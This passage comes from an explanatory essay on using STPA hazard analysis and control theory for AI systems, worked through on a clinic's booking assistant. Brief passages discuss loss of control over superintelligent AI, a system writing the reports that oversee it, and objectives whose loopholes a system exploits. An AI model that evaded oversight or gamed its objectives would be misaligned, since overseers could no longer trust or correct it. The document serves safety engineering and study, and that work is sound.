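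The control structure diagram shows controllers above the things they control, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The table gives a simple version.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Assistant | Update the software; change tool permissions | Error logs, support requests |
| Clinic managers | Staff | Set booking procedures | Staff meetings |
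| Clinic managers | Assistant | Write the standing instructions | Complaints, monthly booking figures |
| Staff | Assistant | Take over a conversation; switch the assistant off | Conversations that the assistant flags |
| Staff | Calendar | Book, move or cancel appointments | The live calendar |
| Assistant | Calendar | Book, move or cancel appointments | A copy from the night before |

An arrow in the diagram means only that a command or report can be sent. Leveson and Thomas stress that commands may not be obeyed and that the diagram can't be run as a simulation. The diagram can still reveal problems before any further analysis. In this example, staff and the assistant control the same calendar, but the assistant's feedback is up to a day old. Staff can also correct the assistant's bookings without the developer finding out.

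**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers four ways each control action could lead to a hazard. The table lists these for "book appointment".

| Type | Unsafe version |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant tells a patient that she has the slot but does not book it |
| Provided | The assistant books 4:30 when the receptionist has already given that slot to somebody else |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant confirms a slot before booking it, and a phone caller takes it in between |
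| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The assistant releases a temporary hold on a slot before the patient replies, then confirms the slot anyway |

The last type applies only to actions with a duration, so the clinic can skip it unless the assistant holds appointment slots. An action can also be unsafe because of its details, for example when the assistant books an upstairs room for a patient who uses a wheelchair.

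Each entry has to describe the actual situation, not what the controller takes it to be. If the second entry said "when the assistant wrongly treats 4:30 as free", it would already assume one cause. The analyst might then overlook others, such as a bug that books 4:30 when the patient chose 4:45.

**Causal scenarios.** The analyst now works backwards from an unsafe action to its possible causes. Take the double booking of 4:30 described earlier, which happened because the assistant relied on a copy of the calendar made before the receptionist filled the slot. This scenario leads to a requirement:

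*The booking program must check the live calendar and write the booking in a single operation, and must refuse if the slot is taken or the calendar does not respond.*

Copying the calendar every minute would make double bookings rarer but would not prevent them. Even checking the live calendar is not enough if the receptionist can fill the slot between the check and the booking, which is why the requirement is for a single operation that does both.

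Leveson and Thomas also ask for scenarios in which the controller acts correctly but the action has no effect. For example, the assistant may send a valid booking while the calendar's server is down. The clinic could therefore require the program to send a confirmation only after the calendar returns a booking number. Ordinary software can enforce both requirements, and they stay useful if the vendor replaces the language model.

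### From hazards to rules for an agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar process to an agent that resolves conflicts in an office calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool works properly.

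The analysis starts by listing what each person values, turns those values into losses, and derives requirements from them. For example, notification emails must not reveal private information without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited to an event when the event changes. The analysis then rewrites the requirements as rules about data and tool calls. A separate program could enforce these rules by blocking some calls, requiring others, allowing safe ones automatically and asking the user about the rest.

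To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the tools and had a program search all possible sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but it found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. The result depends on correct labels, because the rules won't block the email if nobody marks the medical appointment as private. They had checked only the model, and planned to build the enforcement program next.

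Rules that are sensible separately can also conflict. For example, one cautious policy would block all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a scheduling conflict, and another rule requires it to send emails after resolving one, so it could never move a meeting while following both rules.

### Evidence that the method works

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for details. Leveson developed STPA and Thomas helped refine it, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

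In a pilot study of STPA that Google published in 2021, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery, according to Google, would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites the pilot in arguing that the method could complement frontier AI developers' existing safety practices. This is a good result for a modest amount of work, but Google was judging in hindsight, and the judgement concerns the reliability of an online service. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to help. Both accounts can be right, since five months of part-time work is much harder for a clinic to spare than for Google.

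*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considers STPA for machine learning alongside an older method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the functions of a part or the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. For the clinic's calendar tool, FMEA would naturally cover a night when the copying fails. An analyst using STPA would also ask what happens when the copying works as planned while the receptionist keeps taking phone bookings.

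Several projects have adapted STPA to machine learning. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives guidelines that cover harms beyond death, injury and damage to property. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier adaptations and found that they left out the model's development process and the inside of the network. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds both to the control structure, and they demonstrate it alongside ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system. For the clinic, analysing the development process might reveal that nobody checked whether the training conversations included patients writing in a second language.

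*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models to help with hazard analysis. The controllers include the language model, the program that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model and a report that the tool emails while validation errors are unresolved. The paper turns the results into 21 principles for the analysis and 8 for the machinery around it. It says classical STPA never raises these hazards, but it found them with the usual four types of unsafe action. The choice of system is new, because earlier analyses examined the aircraft or the infusion pump and left out the tool used to analyse them.

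These results don't show how closely separate analysts would agree. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write causal scenarios, partly because new practitioners can get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. This suggests the outcome depends a good deal on who does the analysis.

The clinic could measure this by having two teams work separately. Suppose one finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If its 15 scenarios are also half of all those that exist, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 different ones, so about 5 are missing. This assumes the teams work independently and every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher.

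### When the controller is a trained network

In STPA, the analyst identifies the controller's process model. In conventional software, this may be a variable called "aircraft on ground", and an engineer can find every line of code that changes it. The assistant has no such variable for "4:30 is free". Whatever serves the same purpose depends on the text the assistant receives and on billions of weights.

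Leveson and Thomas have a partial answer, because people are also controllers and nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly. The analyst instead asks which belief would explain the unsafe action, and what feedback could produce that belief. This works well for the stale calendar because the cause is in the text the assistant received, which anyone can read.

The analysis works less well if the assistant receives a correct calendar and still offers a slot that is taken. Leveson and Thomas list this among their causes, as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets or ignores. When a pilot makes this kind of mistake, an investigator can ask about tiredness, training or a confusing display, but when the network makes it, the analyst may have nothing more to write than "the model made an error". The clinic can still have the booking program reject the slot, whatever the cause. But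 for an error that no outside program can catch, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Thursday, the analysis ends without an explanation.

DeepSTPA tries to describe what each layer of the network does. This requires each layer to have a function that someone can name, which is plausible for a small image network but less so for a large language model. *RL-STPA* (2026), which covers controllers trained by trial and error, accepts that analysts must reinterpret STPA's steps for trained networks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that learn from examples rather than follow a written procedure.

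Identifying unsafe control actions is another difficulty. The clinic's table contains 12 control actions, so checking each against the four types of unsafe action gives 48 combinations, which is manageable. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, meaning only that every unsafe action belongs to one of them. The analyst can still miss situations in which "book appointment" is unsafe.

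The assistant's replies also influence patients. The possible replies are practically unlimited, but an analyst using STPA can group them. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with broad actions such as "climb" instead of every switch in the cockpit, and the clinic could similarly analyse "advise a patient how urgently to seek care". The analyst would then find a serious hazard of the "not provided" type, in which the assistant books a slot for a patient with chest pain without telling her to call an ambulance. The resulting requirement is hard to enforce, however, because a program would have to recognise every message that describes an emergency.

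Doshi and colleagues instead limit their method to agents with a specific task, arguing that precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose agent. This limit is sensible for the clinic, but it leaves general-purpose assistants without a solution. If an agent can run any code it writes, it nominally has only one control action, "run code", but that action can do almost anything.

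The method also assumes that controllers can constrain what lies below them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a chief executive already controls an organisation with far more collective intelligence than any one person has. It concedes that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different challenge, and that no effective control structure could exist for an uncontrollable AI. It also did not compare STPA with alternatives. A milder control problem can arise at the clinic if the assistant writes the monthly summary of its own bookings, because the managers' feedback then comes from the system they are supposed to be checking.

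Adding controls isn't always the best way to deal with a hazard. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, people who agree that accidents emerge from complexity still disagree about whether extra controls help or just add complexity and risk. In STAMP, redesigning the system to remove a hazard takes priority over adding controls. If the receptionist and the assistant both had to book through one program that accepts only one patient per slot, the clinic would not need an alarm for double bookings.

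### A control stack from hardware to society

STPA does without equations to include people and organisations. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) aims to cover the same range with equations. Perrier sees two gaps in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend: many results apply only to particular models and lack a general theory, and researchers have no shared way to describe how their methods fit together.

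The proposed "alignment control stack" has ten layers: hardware, system software, machine-learning framework, model architecture, training, outputs, interpretability, preferences and rewards, interactions between agents, and society. For each layer, the engineer identifies what to measure and what to change. At the hardware layer, these include temperature and processor speed. At the output layer, a filter can block harmful text or pass uncertain cases to a person.

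The most ambitious part is how the layers connect. Each layer's controller would guarantee something about the layer's behaviour, such as a reachable set or a maximum probability of error, and the layer above would treat that layer as a well-understood plant. For example, if the output layer guaranteed that at most 1 in 10,000 emergencies gets past its filter, the clinic could plan its nurses' work around that figure. The guarantee would have to hold for the messages the clinic's patients actually send.

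Perrier illustrates the connection with a toy model of two layers. In the training layer, each step changes the network's weights by a chosen update plus random noise. In the output layer, a safety score is a fixed weighted sum of those weights, plus noise. A Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a state from noisy measurements, infers the weights from the scores, and a controller uses these estimates to choose the next update. Perrier states that this combination is provably optimal.

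The proof doesn't apply to the example as written. Suppose the network has two weights and the score is their sum. Weights of 1 and 2 give the same score as weights of 2 and 1, and the two pairs keep giving equal scores if they receive the same updates and noise. The difference between the weights can't be worked out from the scores, and the noise makes it more uncertain at each step, so the filter never settles into the steady state that the solution assumes. In Kalman's terms, the weights are not observable from the scores, although a developer could read them directly. The printed formula for the updates also pushes the weights towards zero instead of towards their target. An engineer could repair both faults, but they show that even the simplest link between two layers needs checking.

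Perrier also answers several objections. One is that the calculations would be intractable, even if the theory were sound, because language models have too many variables, are too nonlinear and behave in ways that emerge from complex interactions. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control are designed to deal with uncertainty, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, already works in real time without finding a perfect solution.

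This reply is only partly convincing. Robust control needs a bound on the uncertainty and stochastic control needs its probability distribution, but nobody has established either for a large language model in general use. As the bounds for attention showed, a bound can be mathematically valid and still far too large to help. Planning ahead works for a vehicle because engineers have a good short-term model of how it moves, but they have no comparable model of what a patient will write next.

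Other critics consider interpretability more direct, because it aims to understand and change a model's internal workings. Perrier regards the two as complementary and gives interpretability its own layer. Interpretability can identify the variables that matter, and control theory can then help decide how to change them. The steering methods described earlier give this view some experimental support, since they combine learned measurements of a model's activations with feedback rules. However, those experiments cover one model at a time and do not connect several layers of the stack.

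Perrier accepts that precise objectives can lead a system to exploit their loopholes, but argues that every method based on optimisation has this problem. In reply to those who prefer to learn from experiments and gradual deployment, Perrier recommends using formal theory to decide when and how to adapt.

The stack is most useful now as a checklist for where controls could go. Its chain of guarantees is still a proposal, supported by a toy model but no experiments. STPA is more developed. It has already produced requirements that engineers can build and test, although it hasn't been shown to work better than other methods for AI systems. The clinic should start with STPA, because it could check every layer of the model's hardware, training and outputs and still not discover that the receptionist has no way to tell the assistant about a phone booking.
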